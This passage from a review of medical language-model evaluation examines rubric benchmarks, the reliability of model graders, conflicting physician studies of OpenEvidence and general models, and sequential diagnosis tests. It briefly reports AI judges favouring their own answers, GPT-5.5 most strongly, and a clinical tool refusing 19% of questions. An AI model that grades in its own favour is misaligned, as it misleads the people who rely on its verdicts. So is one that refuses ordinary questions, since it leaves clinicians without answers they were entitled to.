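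The newest results come from Hisada and colleagues in November 2026. On their 79 adapted conversations, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.63, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.61 and GPT-6.1-Sol scored 0.57. The 18 models did best at following instructions (0.72 on average) and worst at context awareness (0.38), the category closest to testing whether a model notices an unstated risk, such as a risk to the liver in a question about tablets. These scores can't be compared with those on the English original because the physicians corrected the rubrics as well as adapting them. But they show that rubric tests still separate leading models, which MedQA no longer does.

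### MedHELM

HealthBench covers only replying to a message. Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM*, set out to cover the rest of a clinician's work as well. A clinician on the team organized tasks from an earlier review into 98 tasks in 21 subcategories and five categories: decision support, note writing, communication with patients, research, and administration. Then 29 clinicians from 14 specialties assigned each subcategory to a category, matching the intended one 96.7% of the time, and suggested additions. The final taxonomy has 121 tasks in 22 subcategories.

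The team matched this taxonomy with 37 benchmarks, at least one for each subcategory. Fourteen are private, partly to prevent contamination. The scoring method depends on the task. A multiple-choice answer or a calculated number must match the reference, and billing codes get a score that balances missed codes against false ones. For free text, a jury of three language models rates accuracy, completeness and clarity on a five-point scale, and the program averages their ratings.

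Nine models from 2024 and early 2025 took the tests. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, which both reason at length before answering, each won 66% of their head-to-head comparisons with other models, and Gemini 1.5 Pro came last with 23%. Models had particular trouble calculating medical scores, writing database queries and assigning billing codes. By category, their average scores were:

| Category | Range across the nine models |
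|---|---|
| Communication with patients | 0.76–0.89 |
| Note writing | 0.74–0.85 |
| Decision support | 0.63–0.77 |
| Research | 0.65–0.75 |
| Administration | 0.53–0.63 |

Bedi, Cui and colleagues conclude that models are strongest at writing and weakest at administration. That may be true, but the table is poor evidence for it because the scoring method differs between categories. The jury marked all the note-writing benchmarks and was generous, with average clarity ratings between 4.7 and 5.0 out of 5. All five administrative benchmarks required matching answers or codes, so a wrong referral decision gets nothing, while a mediocre discharge summary can get 4 out of 5. Comparisons between models within one category are more trustworthy than comparisons between categories.

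### Checking the grader

One way to check a model grader is to have physicians mark the same replies and count how often the grader agrees with them. This raw agreement can be misleadingly high when graders mostly disagree about which criteria a reply met. Suppose two graders each check the same 100 criteria and each marks 10 as met, but only three of those criteria are the same for both. Each has marked seven criteria as met that the other has not, and both have marked the remaining 83 as not met. They agree on 86 of the 100 criteria, a raw agreement of 0.86.

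Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Two graders who each randomly marked 10% of criteria as met would be expected to agree on 82% of them (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82). With an observed agreement of 0.86, κ = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.22. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

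Arora and colleagues dealt with the same problem using macro-F1, which scores the grader separately on "met" and "not met" verdicts and averages the two scores. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria in their validation data as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would have a raw agreement of 77% but a macro-F1 of about 0.44. GPT-4.1 reached 0.71. However, this check used only the 34 consensus criteria, whereas most of HealthBench's criteria are specific to one conversation.

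*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the largest audit of model graders. It tested 21 models as judges on three general benchmarks, none of them medical, and collected about 541,000 judgements. On MT-Bench, where a judge picks the better of two replies, every model's raw agreement with humans was 0.34 to 0.41 higher than its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge on that benchmark, had a raw agreement of 0.85 and a kappa of 0.51.

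Chance correction explains only part of that gap. If the three verdicts (first reply, second reply or tie) were equally likely, a raw agreement of 0.85 would correspond to a kappa of about 0.78. Much of the gap probably comes from judges' trouble with ties, because the raw figure leaves out comparisons that humans called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. The advice to report kappa is still sound. However, the average gaps on the other two benchmarks were 24 and 10 points, so subtracting 35 points from the raw agreement in other studies would not be a reliable correction.

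Norman and colleagues also found that a judge that does well on one benchmark may do badly on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench but second from last on JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers. HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, had a kappa of 0.49 on JudgeBench, compared with 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. A judge can also make the same errors consistently. Qwen 3 8B gave nearly identical verdicts when it judged the same pairs again, yet it had the strongest bias of any judge towards a reply's position in the pair. A grader that sees one reply at a time, as in HealthBench, cannot have this bias, but it could be consistently too lenient.

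In healthcare, a judge's measured agreement with experts also depends on how the human reference is chosen. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of such studies, describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51%. The 83% figure is easy to reach when experts disagree, because almost any verdict will match at least one of them.

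### Yes-or-no criteria and trained judges

MedHELM's jury gives ratings from 1 to 5, while HealthBench's grader answers yes or no. Some evidence supports the yes-or-no design. Jiang and colleagues cite CheckEval, a study outside medicine in which splitting a rating into yes-or-no questions raised the average agreement among 12 judge models by 0.45. That figure is not corrected for chance agreement, which may account for part of the gain. But a real improvement is plausible, because two judges can easily disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4.

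A vague criterion is hard to score reliably, even with a yes-or-no format. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) had three models judge replies to users who showed signs of psychosis, and compared their majority vote with a human consensus. Kappa was 0.97 for whether the reply failed to refer the user to help, which is fairly easy to see in the text, but 0.34 for whether it embellished the user's beliefs, which takes much more judgement. The majority vote's overall kappa was 0.74, about the same as Gemini's alone (0.75).

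Another remedy is to train a judge on doctors' verdicts. In *MLB*, a Chinese benchmark from Ant Group with 22 datasets, two copies of GPT-4o first scored each open-ended answer from 0 to 1 (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026). If the scores differed by more than 0.25, a physician decided. The researchers then trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, on 19,000 of the experts' decisions about individual scoring points, and tested it on disputed questions held out of the training data.

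| Judge on disputed answers | Accuracy | Kappa with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66% | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 71% | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on 2,000 decisions | 83% | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on 19,000 decisions | 92% | 0.81 |

GPT-5's low kappa reflects strictness rather than random scoring. The experts agreed with 94% of the points it awarded, but it awarded only 54% of the points that they did. The trained judge learned how strict to be, which is useful within MLB. However, it may have learned this panel's habits rather than good medical judgement in general, and He and colleagues did not test it on another benchmark. The selection of cases is also a weakness, because two copies of GPT-4o are likely to make the same mistakes, and an answer that both scored wrongly in the same way never reached a physician.

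MLB's main results need the same caution as MedHELM's. Kimi-K2-Instruct came first of ten models with 77.3 out of 100, but scored only 61.3 on tasks for patients, such as choosing a hospital department or explaining a report. He et al. interpret this as a gap between knowing medicine and applying it. However, the patient tasks are multiple-choice questions, and a model must pick the right option in all three shuffled versions of a question, which is a stricter rule than the one for open-ended answers. Kimi scored 73.2 on knowledge questions under the same rule, so a gap of about 12 points remains.

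### Long answers and familiar answers

Long replies have an advantage under a rubric because most criteria award points for content, and each extra paragraph is another chance to meet one. A longer reply also has more room for mistakes, but it loses points only for mistakes the rubric lists. In the invented case, a model that listed every possible complication of diabetes would probably mention the liver somewhere and collect the 10 points, although a busy doctor might stop reading before reaching it. Bedi, Cui and colleagues make a similar criticism of HealthBench, arguing that its rubrics reward exhaustive and risk-averse replies.

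This advantage comes from the rubric, so even a perfectly fair grader would not remove it. A grader might also prefer long text for its own sake. Norman and colleagues found almost no such preference in their pairwise comparisons, where the correlation between extra length and a favourable verdict was at most 0.01 for all 21 judges. They tested only one prompt and no medical text, but the rubric is probably the more serious source of the problem.

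HealthBench Professional corrects for length by deducting 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000, so a 5,000-character reply loses about 9 points out of 100. This discourages padding, but it also penalises replies that are long for good reason, such as discharge instructions for a patient on ten drugs. Jiang and colleagues suggest scoring completeness and correctness separately. They cite a study of expert writing tasks in which models covered more than two thirds of the checklist items on average, but the best model scored only 33 out of 100 for coverage and accuracy combined. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) inserts errors into o3's HealthBench answers and grades them again, which exposes false statements that no criterion covers.

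Self-preference is harder to measure. Norman and colleagues cite earlier research showing that language models recognise and favour their own output. One likely reason is that their own writing style is more familiar to them. Another concern in medicine is that a grader with the same mistaken medical information as the tested model will mark the error as correct. Hiding the name of the model that wrote a reply does not prevent either problem.

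GPT-5.4 is both the grader for HealthBench Professional and the model behind its top score. Any bias in its own favour was probably small, because it gave Claude Opus 4.7 almost as many points as plain GPT-5.4. Hisada and colleagues used Qwen3.8-27B as their grader, and it ranked seventh of 18 by its own grading. They also used Gemini 3.8 Flash to regrade replies from nine of the models. The two graders agreed on 86% of verdicts (a kappa of 0.72), and the study's conclusions stayed the same. Adding a second grader from another developer is the simplest safeguard, although it cannot catch errors that both graders share.

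### Physicians disagree too

Defenders of model graders reply that physicians are not a perfect standard either. In HealthBench's validation data, which contain 60,896 physician verdicts, the physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. Three benchmarks allow a direct comparison:

| Benchmark and grader | Measure | Grader with physicians | Physicians with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, GPT-4.1 | Macro-F1 | 0.71 | 0.57–0.73, depending on the theme |
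| JHealthBench-L, Qwen3.8-27B | Kappa | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| MedHELM, jury of three models | Intraclass correlation | 0.47 | 0.43 |

An intraclass correlation measures agreement on graded ratings, with 1 as perfect agreement. The 2025 preprint *MedHELM*, by Bedi, Cui and colleagues, reports that its jury agrees with clinicians more than clinicians agree with each other, but this comparison is based on 56 replies. The jury scored 0.47, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.69. On clinical notes alone it scored 0.31, below both the clinicians (0.46) and the simple word-overlap measure ROUGE-L (0.45).

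The Japanese figures look like a clear win for the grader, but the two columns measure different things. Hisada and colleagues compared the grader with final labels on which a group including physicians had settled after discussing disagreements, and compared each physician with another physician, who also makes mistakes. A rough calculation puts them on the same footing. Suppose that each physician gives the right verdict with probability q and that their mistakes are independent. Two physicians then agree with probability

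q² + (1 − q)² = 0.756

where 0.756 is the agreement that the study observed. This gives q ≈ 0.86, and one physician would have a kappa of about 0.7 with the right answers. The grader is therefore about as accurate as a single physician, which is still impressive for a model small enough to run locally.

A model grader that is as accurate as one physician is good enough for many purposes, such as comparing two models over thousands of replies. But its mistakes may not average out as those of a group of physicians do. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in leniency between physicians explain only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so physicians' mistakes are mostly not biased in one direction, and many cancel out when a large group does the grading. If a single model grader wrongly accepts an outdated treatment, it will do so in every reply that recommends it, and developers who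 tune their models to score well with that grader will teach them to recommend that treatment.

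## What does review by clinicians add, and why do its verdicts conflict?

A rubric catches only the errors its writers thought of. A clinician who reads the whole answer can object to anything else that is wrong or missing, and can tell whether a busy colleague could act on the advice. But clinicians disagree with one another, and the design of a study can affect which model they favour. In the summer of 2026, two physician reviews of overlapping products reached opposite conclusions.

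### How a clinician panel works

Singhal and colleagues set the pattern in the 2023 Med-PaLM paper by asking clinicians to rate answers to 140 questions from the public, some written by models and some by other clinicians. The raters judged that 92.6% of Med-PaLM's answers agreed with the scientific consensus, compared with 92.9% of the clinicians'. They also judged that 5.9% of Med-PaLM's answers and 5.7% of the clinicians' might lead to harm. However, they found incorrect or inappropriate content in 18.7% of Med-PaLM's answers and only 1.4% of the clinicians'. Whether the model matched the clinicians therefore depended on the criterion. Only one clinician rated each answer, so a low rating could reflect a strict rater rather than a bad answer.

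Later panels have had to make the same design choices. Specialists and generalists want different things from an answer, as they do when deciding whether to refer the invented patient, so the choice of reviewers affects the verdict. Hiding the model's name reduces bias, though reviewers may still recognize the model from an answer's length and layout. Reviewers who score each answer separately can judge whether it is good enough, but some may be stricter than others. Asking them which of two answers is better avoids differences in strictness, but the better answer may still be dangerous. Reviewers who work from memory can also miss a wrong threshold that they would have caught by checking the guideline.

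In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) sampled 507 vignettes from a collection written by Kenyan nurses. Fifty-one Kenyan doctors, more than half with under a year's experience, had answered the vignettes by hand, and five models from 2025, including o3 and GPT-4.1, answered the same ones. A panel of six experienced family physicians in Kenya, working in pairs, then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria without knowing its origin. If two scores differed by more than one point, the raters discussed them, and if they still disagreed, a third physician decided. If the scores differed by exactly one point, the lower one stood.

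The doctors averaged 2.86 for following guidelines, while the five models averaged between 4.25 and 4.72. For including all critical information, the doctors averaged 2.58 and the models between 4.16 and 4.68. The models also scored higher on both criteria about harm.

These gaps are too large to be rater noise, but the doctors and the models had different instructions. The doctors were told to advise a front-line nurse, and their median answer was 100 words. The models were told to answer as a professor of primary healthcare and draw on local guidelines, and their median answers ranged from 377 to 1,015 words. Under this rubric, a doctor who leaves out what a competent nurse already knows loses marks for omissions. The difference in length also made it easier to guess whether a doctor or a model had written an answer.

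Agreement between the raters was low, with a weighted kappa between 0.07 and 0.55 for the doctors' answers and between −0.10 and 0.40 for the models'. This is probably partly because most model answers scored 4 or 5, and kappa tends to be low when scores hardly vary. The study is good evidence that models write fuller advice than junior doctors, but weak evidence about who would treat a patient better.

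### General models ahead of clinical tools

OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are language-model tools that answer clinicians' questions from medical literature. In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found that three general models, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored higher than these tools on 1,000 items from MedQA and HealthBench.

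*Nature Medicine*'s published *Peer Review File* records the referees' serious objections to the study. OpenAI had made HealthBench, the only grader (GPT-4.1) and one of the leading models. The questions were public, so the models could have been trained on them. The researchers had queried the clinical tools through a browser but the general models through a programming interface (API), and this difference can change the length and format of answers. The study included no physician review. One referee wrote that incremental revision could not fix these problems.

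The researchers responded with newer models, a panel of three model graders and a new test, which became the most important part of the study. The new test used 100 questions that clinicians had typed into a private GPT service at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. Twelve US physicians scored the answers from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. Three of the physicians scored each answer.

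| System | Average score (1–4) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview (the summary in Google Search) | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 |

All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the two clinical tools, but they agreed much less on individual answers, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.10 to 0.20. Both results can be true because each physician gave about 150 sets of scores, and random differences mostly cancel out over that many.

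OpenEvidence scored only 2.84 for clarity. If the overall score is a plain average of the four criteria, it averaged about 3.37 on the other three, so poor clarity accounts for much of its deficit in the overall score. UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the questions. If raters gave every refusal a 1, its actual answers averaged about 3.7, level with the best general models. The physicians did not flag significantly more harmful or invented content in one system than in another, so the study does not show that the general models were safer.

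The general models also led on the public benchmarks. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives Gemini 97.4% on MedQA, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. On HealthBench, GPT scored 88.0%, while the clinical tools scored just over 60%. This part of the comparison is less fair because the clinical tools' answers dated from autumn 2025 and the general models' from February 2026. The three general models being tested were also the HealthBench graders. The most critical referee therefore wanted the physicians' scores treated as the main evidence, and the researchers agreed.

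### The reaction

*Nature Medicine* published the study on 12 June 2026. OpenEvidence called for a retraction and an apology, as Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist*. The company said the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest because it had refused their request for access to its API for a competing in-house tool. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, replied that they stood by the results and had disclosed relevant interests as the journal required. UpToDate objected that the sample was small, that outsiders could not reproduce it and that the study lacked a rigorous clinical reference standard.

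OpenEvidence's main technical argument, which Kucharski quotes in *Benchmark bickering*, was that the public benchmarks were contaminated. That is a reasonable objection to the MedQA and HealthBench results, but it doesn't explain the physicians' scores, because the hospital's questions had never been public. OpenEvidence has also continued to use MedQA, announcing in September that its new Darwin model had scored 100% (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). MedQA's answer key contains errors, so a perfect score may itself be a sign of contamination.

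Brett Beaulieu-Jones and Shamim Nemati replied formally to the study in *Limited benchmarks constrain the conclusions of a general-purpose versus clinical AI comparison*. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites both. The objection in the reply's title also applies to the hospital questions, though less strongly. One hundred questions from one hospital system can show that products differ on that system's questions, but not whether specialised tools are worse in general.

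### OpenEvidence ahead of general models

Soon afterwards, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, reported the opposite result. They used 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence in one week of June 2026, lightly reworded to protect privacy. For each question, a physician in the matching specialty compared two answers without knowing which systems had written them. In all, 149 physicians made 1,156 comparisons. The main measure was the win difference:

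win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

OpenEvidence had a win difference of 24.7 points for accuracy, compared with −1.5 for Claude Opus 4.8, −2.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and −21.1 for GPT-5.5. Its lead was largest for source quality, at 38.8 points. These figures measure how reviewers rated its answers against other models' answers, not how many of its answers were correct. Against GPT-5.5, reviewers rated OpenEvidence more accurate in 45% of comparisons, less accurate in 15% and about equal in 40%. When only "much better" counted as a win, OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy fell to 9.6 points.

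OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the reviewers, but none of the researchers is affiliated with the company, and they fixed their analysis plan in advance. They also checked for some obvious sources of bias. OpenEvidence led on accuracy by 22.6 points among reviewers who had no account with it and by 33.8 points among those who did. It also led when its answer was the shorter of the two.

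The reviewers may also not be typical, because only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians the company emailed completed the survey. They took a median of about two minutes per comparison, which is hardly enough time to read two long answers and check them against a guideline. In the main analysis they could not see the citations, so their ratings of source quality must reflect how well sourced the text sounded. Agreement between reviewers was again modest, with a weighted kappa of 0.23 to 0.38 on four criteria and 0.09 on how easy an answer was to verify.

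### Why the two reviews disagree

| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of questions | NYU Langone's private GPT service | OpenEvidence |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| OpenEvidence version | February 2026, through a browser | June 2026, through an API |
| Reviewers | 12 physicians, with no known matching by specialty | 149 physicians, matched by specialty |
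| Task | Score each answer | Choose the better of two |
| Criteria | Correctness, completeness, safety, clarity | Accuracy, completeness, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability |
| Answer format | Each system's own layout | The same layout for all; most reviewers saw no citations |
| Ties to the products | Alleged interest in a competing tool | OpenEvidence ran and paid for the survey |

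The source of the questions may explain part of the conflict, because doctors take different questions to different tools. Adam Rodman, a physician who was not involved in the first study, told Spichak that he looks up a drug dose in OpenEvidence but takes a tricky case to a general model. Each study drew some of its questions from the kind of product that won. However, the studies also disagreed on HealthBench questions, which both used. OpenEvidence was well behind the general models when other models marked its answers against the rubrics, but 14 points ahead on accuracy when Feng and colleagues had physicians compare the answers.

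The use of newer general models can't explain the reversal either, because both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, which beat OpenEvidence in the first and lost to it in the second. OpenEvidence may have improved between February and June, but outsiders can't easily tell because the product has no public version number.

Differences in criteria and format probably explain much of the conflict. OpenEvidence did worst on clarity in the first study, and the second neither asked about clarity nor kept each system's own layout. OpenEvidence's largest lead in the second study was in source quality, but the first did not assess citations. The studies conflict less on correctness, the most important criterion in both, than the headlines suggest. In the *Peer Review File*, Vishwanath and colleagues describe OpenEvidence's correctness as comparable to that of the general models, and Feng and colleagues'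 reviewers often saw no difference in accuracy.

The first study therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that physicians found the general models' answers better overall, and especially clearer, on one hospital's questions in February 2026. The second supports the claim that, on questions from OpenEvidence's own users in June, physicians who chose to take part preferred the content of OpenEvidence's answers. Neither study had an independent reference answer for each question, so neither measured how often any system was right. The second study is easier to check because its questions, answers and ratings are public, so a team without ties to any of the products could have the answers graded again.

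*Battle of the Bots*, a separate comparison of 15 tools on 126 questions about bone and joint infections, ranked OpenEvidence and Microsoft Copilot first, closely followed by ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models are older, but the result is some evidence that OpenEvidence can do well outside its own survey.

### Where model graders and physicians differ

Feng and colleagues also had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 judge the same pairs of answers. Like the physicians, the models generally ranked OpenEvidence first, but they ranked the other systems differently. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy, although the physicians had ranked it last on all five criteria. All three models tended to report larger differences between systems than the physicians did.

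The researchers measured agreement on the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Averaged over the five criteria, it was 0.47 for Gemini, 0.27 for Claude and −0.20 for GPT-5.5. Combining the three judges gave −0.07, which was lower than Gemini or Claude alone.

These correlations somewhat overstate the disagreement. With only four systems, swapping two adjacent ones in the ranking lowers tau from 1 to 0.67, and the physicians rated Claude and Gemini almost equally on accuracy. The judges also used minimal reasoning. But GPT-5.5's bias toward itself is too large to dismiss, and is a good reason not to let a model judge a comparison in which it competes.

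### What clinicians prefer and what they rate as safe

Feng and colleagues argue that choosing between two answers is more accurate than scoring against a fixed rubric, but a preference may reflect many things besides safety. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues examined this in *I Can't Believe It's Not Safer*, using data from MOOVE, an online platform where clinicians both choose between two answers and rate each one from −2 to +2. A rating of −1 or −2 means the answer is unsafe, misleading or inadequate. Across 18,685 preferences from 736 clinicians, they found that models clinicians often preferred could still often fail on harm and accuracy.

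A later paper from the same team, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), extends the data to 26,804 preferences. It ranks models with the Bradley–Terry method, which gives each model a strength s based on its wins and losses. In the usual form of the method,

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

The open model GPT-OSS 120B ranked first with a strength of 0.82, and Llama 3.3 70B ranked second from last with −0.53. The formula implies that clinicians would prefer GPT-OSS in about 79% of comparisons between the two. Yet GPT-OSS failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of its ratings, compared with 6.8% for Llama. The rank correlation between preference and harmlessness failures, calculated across the 12 models in the paper's main table, is about zero, although a figure in the paper gives −0.64.

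The models did not all answer the same questions, which Elhassan and colleagues acknowledge is a serious weakness in the comparison. Some models had to interpret heart tracings, a task where about 90% of answers failed on harm or accuracy, and others did not. A model's failure rate therefore depends partly on the cases it received.

Having the same clinician compare two answers to the same question gives better evidence, and the results are less alarming. Clinicians chose the answer they had rated more harmful only 4.0% of the time, and the less accurate one 2.1% of the time. In 46% of comparisons the preferred answer was no safer than the other, but in most of these the two were tied on safety. If both answers are safe, it is reasonable to choose the clearer one.

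In the same paper, length, clarity and completeness predicted preferences slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness (a pseudo-R² of 0.59 versus 0.55, where higher means a better fit). Elhassan and colleagues call the first group surface features. That label doesn't suit completeness, because an answer that omits a necessary test is clinically worse. The two groups also overlap a great deal in what they predict, since together they reach only 0.73.

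The paper's remedy is to reverse a vote whenever the clinician rated the losing answer as safer or more accurate. This can change at most about 6% of votes, and it does nothing when the answers are equally unsafe, because one of them still wins. A panel needs to rate each answer separately to find those cases.

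## Do models reason well when a case unfolds step by step?

The physicians in those reviews judged one answer to one question. Real cases usually take several rounds of questions and tests before the doctor commits to a diagnosis. Many researchers suspect that models do worse at this than at exams, and *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) gives figures that support the suspicion. The review classed 21 of 39 medical benchmarks as tests of knowledge, 15 as tests of practice and three as a mixture. Leading models scored 84–90% on the knowledge tests and 45–69% on the practice tests.

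### Why the two ranges do not measure one gap

It is tempting to subtract one range from the other and conclude that a model loses about 30 points on its way from the exam hall to the ward. But the scores come from different models doing different tasks under different scoring rules, as some of the review's detailed figures show:

| Benchmark | Task | Best model listed | What the score counts | Score |
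|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Multiple-choice exam questions | GPT-4 | Correct answers | 78.6% |
| DiagnosisArena | 1,113 difficult cases from medical journals | o3-mini | Correct first-choice diagnoses | 45.8% |
| MedAgentBench | 300 tasks in a simulated hospital record system | Claude 3.5 | Tasks completed | 69.7% |
| HealthBench | 5,000 conversations | o3 | Rubric points | 60% |

HealthBench's 60% is a share of rubric points, not of correct replies. DiagnosisArena, which the review counts as evidence of weakness in models, is also hard for doctors. Practising physicians averaged 20% on its cases, less than half o3-mini's score.

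The upper range, 84–90%, is also doubtful. The 78.6% for MedQA falls below it, while the review's introduction cites 96% for o1-preview on the same test. The review also gives ranges of 70–79% for knowledge tests and 46–70% for practice tests, which meet at 70%. Its 40–50% for safety rests on a single benchmark, CSEDB, for which the detailed figures give an average of 54.7%. Gong and colleagues warn that the metrics are not directly comparable and that they have low certainty in comparisons between benchmarks, which is hard to reconcile with their claim to have quantified the gap.

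Models may well be worse at clinical practice than at exams. To measure the difference, researchers need to give the same model the same cases both as exam questions and step by step.

### How a sequential test works

In a sequential test, the model starts with a sentence or two about the patient. It can then request details of the patient's history, an examination or a test. A second program holds the rest of the case and reveals only what the model requests. The model revises its differential after each reply and decides when it has enough information to commit to a diagnosis. Researchers score that diagnosis, and sometimes also the cost of the tests or the choice of questions.

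Suppose the test uses the invented patient and begins with "a 60-year-old with type 2 diabetes comes in for a routine review". A model that never orders liver enzymes will not get the AST result of 80. A model can also order them but miss what they mean, or stop as soon as it has explained something else. An exam question that prints all the results tests only whether the model misses what they mean.

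Johri and colleagues compared the two forms directly in CRAFT-MD (2025) by turning written vignettes into conversations in which one model played the patient and the tested model asked the questions. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 82% on the vignettes to 62.7% in conversations of several turns, a drop that Gong and colleagues cite as evidence of the gap. This is much better evidence than the two ranges because the underlying cases stayed the same, but it doesn't show why accuracy fell. GPT-4 may have failed to ask for important facts, or it may have obtained them and failed to combine the scattered replies. Vague answers from the simulated patient could also have lowered the score.

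Some drops are only arithmetic. Cha, Zhao and Zong (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases*, tested four models on 189 cases from the Chinese licensing exam, each with two to four questions. DeepSeek-R1 answered 89.9% of the questions correctly but got every question right in only 79.9% of the cases. For GPT-4o, the figures were 83.5% and 65.6%. If a model answers each question correctly with probability p and its mistakes are independent, it gets all n questions in a case right with probability pⁿ. The cases had 2.5 questions on average, so for DeepSeek-R1

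0.899^2.5 ≈ 0.77

which is slightly below what it achieved. The lower case score is what anyone would expect from a model that makes occasional mistakes, and no sign that it loses the thread. Cha and colleagues also put each question in a separate conversation, so no model had to build on its own earlier answer. The arithmetic still matters in a clinic, though. A model that is right 95% of the time at each of ten necessary steps gets all ten right only about 60% of the time.

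In an early sequential test, Hager and colleagues (2024) used the hospital records of 2,400 patients with one of four common abdominal conditions, such as appendicitis, and let models gather information before diagnosing. The models did significantly worse than physicians, failed to follow guidelines and were sensitive to the order in which they received the information. These were open models of the Llama 2 generation, so the accuracy results are out of date. The check on order is still worth running, because a diagnosis shouldn't depend on whether the blood test or the scan comes first. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026) built MR-Bench from hospital data and found a pronounced gap between exam performance and accuracy on real clinical decisions.

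### Microsoft's sequential diagnosis benchmark

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) built a much harder test from 304 case discussions in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The journal picks these cases for teaching, and they range from Covid-19 pneumonia to tumour-induced low blood sugar in a newborn. At the start of one case, the doctor or model learns little more than that a 29-year-old woman is in hospital with a sore throat and bleeding near a tonsil, and that her symptoms have not improved with antimicrobial drugs. The doctor or model can then ask questions, order specific tests or give a final diagnosis, which ends the case.

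A language model called the Gatekeeper (o4-mini) holds the full case. It refuses vague requests such as "blood work" and does not interpret results. If someone orders a test that the real patient never had, the Gatekeeper generates a plausible result, because replying "not available" would reveal that the test did not lead to the diagnosis. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies and flagged eight as possible problems, none of which revealed the diagnosis. However, the Gatekeeper has access to the final diagnosis, so its made-up results may still fit the true disease more closely than real tests would, with fewer false alarms.

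Another model, o3, scores how closely the final diagnosis matches the published one on a five-point scale. A score of at least 4 counts as correct, meaning that treatment would be largely the same. Physicians who regraded 112 diagnoses disagreed with only five of o3's scores, and thought four of those were too strict. The benchmark also adds up the cost of each case, at $300 per visit plus the price of the tests, to discourage models from ordering every test.

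Microsoft's own entry, MAI-DxO, has a single model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diagnoses, and another picks up to three tests per round. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth looks for cheaper tests and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. The 2025 results were:

| Who or what diagnosed | Correct | Average cost per case |
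|---|---|---|
| Physicians without references | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Most of the accuracy comes from o3. Adding the panel without a budget limit raised accuracy by about three points, which was not statistically significant, but combining several panels did produce a significant gain. With o3, the panel mainly saved money. Weaker models gained more accuracy, and the average gain across models was 11 points.

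Two examples suggest how the panel helps. One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitizer. Plain o3 focused on a toxic reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering anything and solved the case for $795. A Chinese news report, 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), describes a patient with weak legs, bleeding gums and lost teeth. Plain GPT-5 focused on nerve disease. The panel identified the patient's gastric bypass and low fruit intake, and confirmed scurvy with a vitamin C test. In both cases the plain model stuck to its first impression, a failure doctors call anchoring.

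### Was the comparison with doctors fair?

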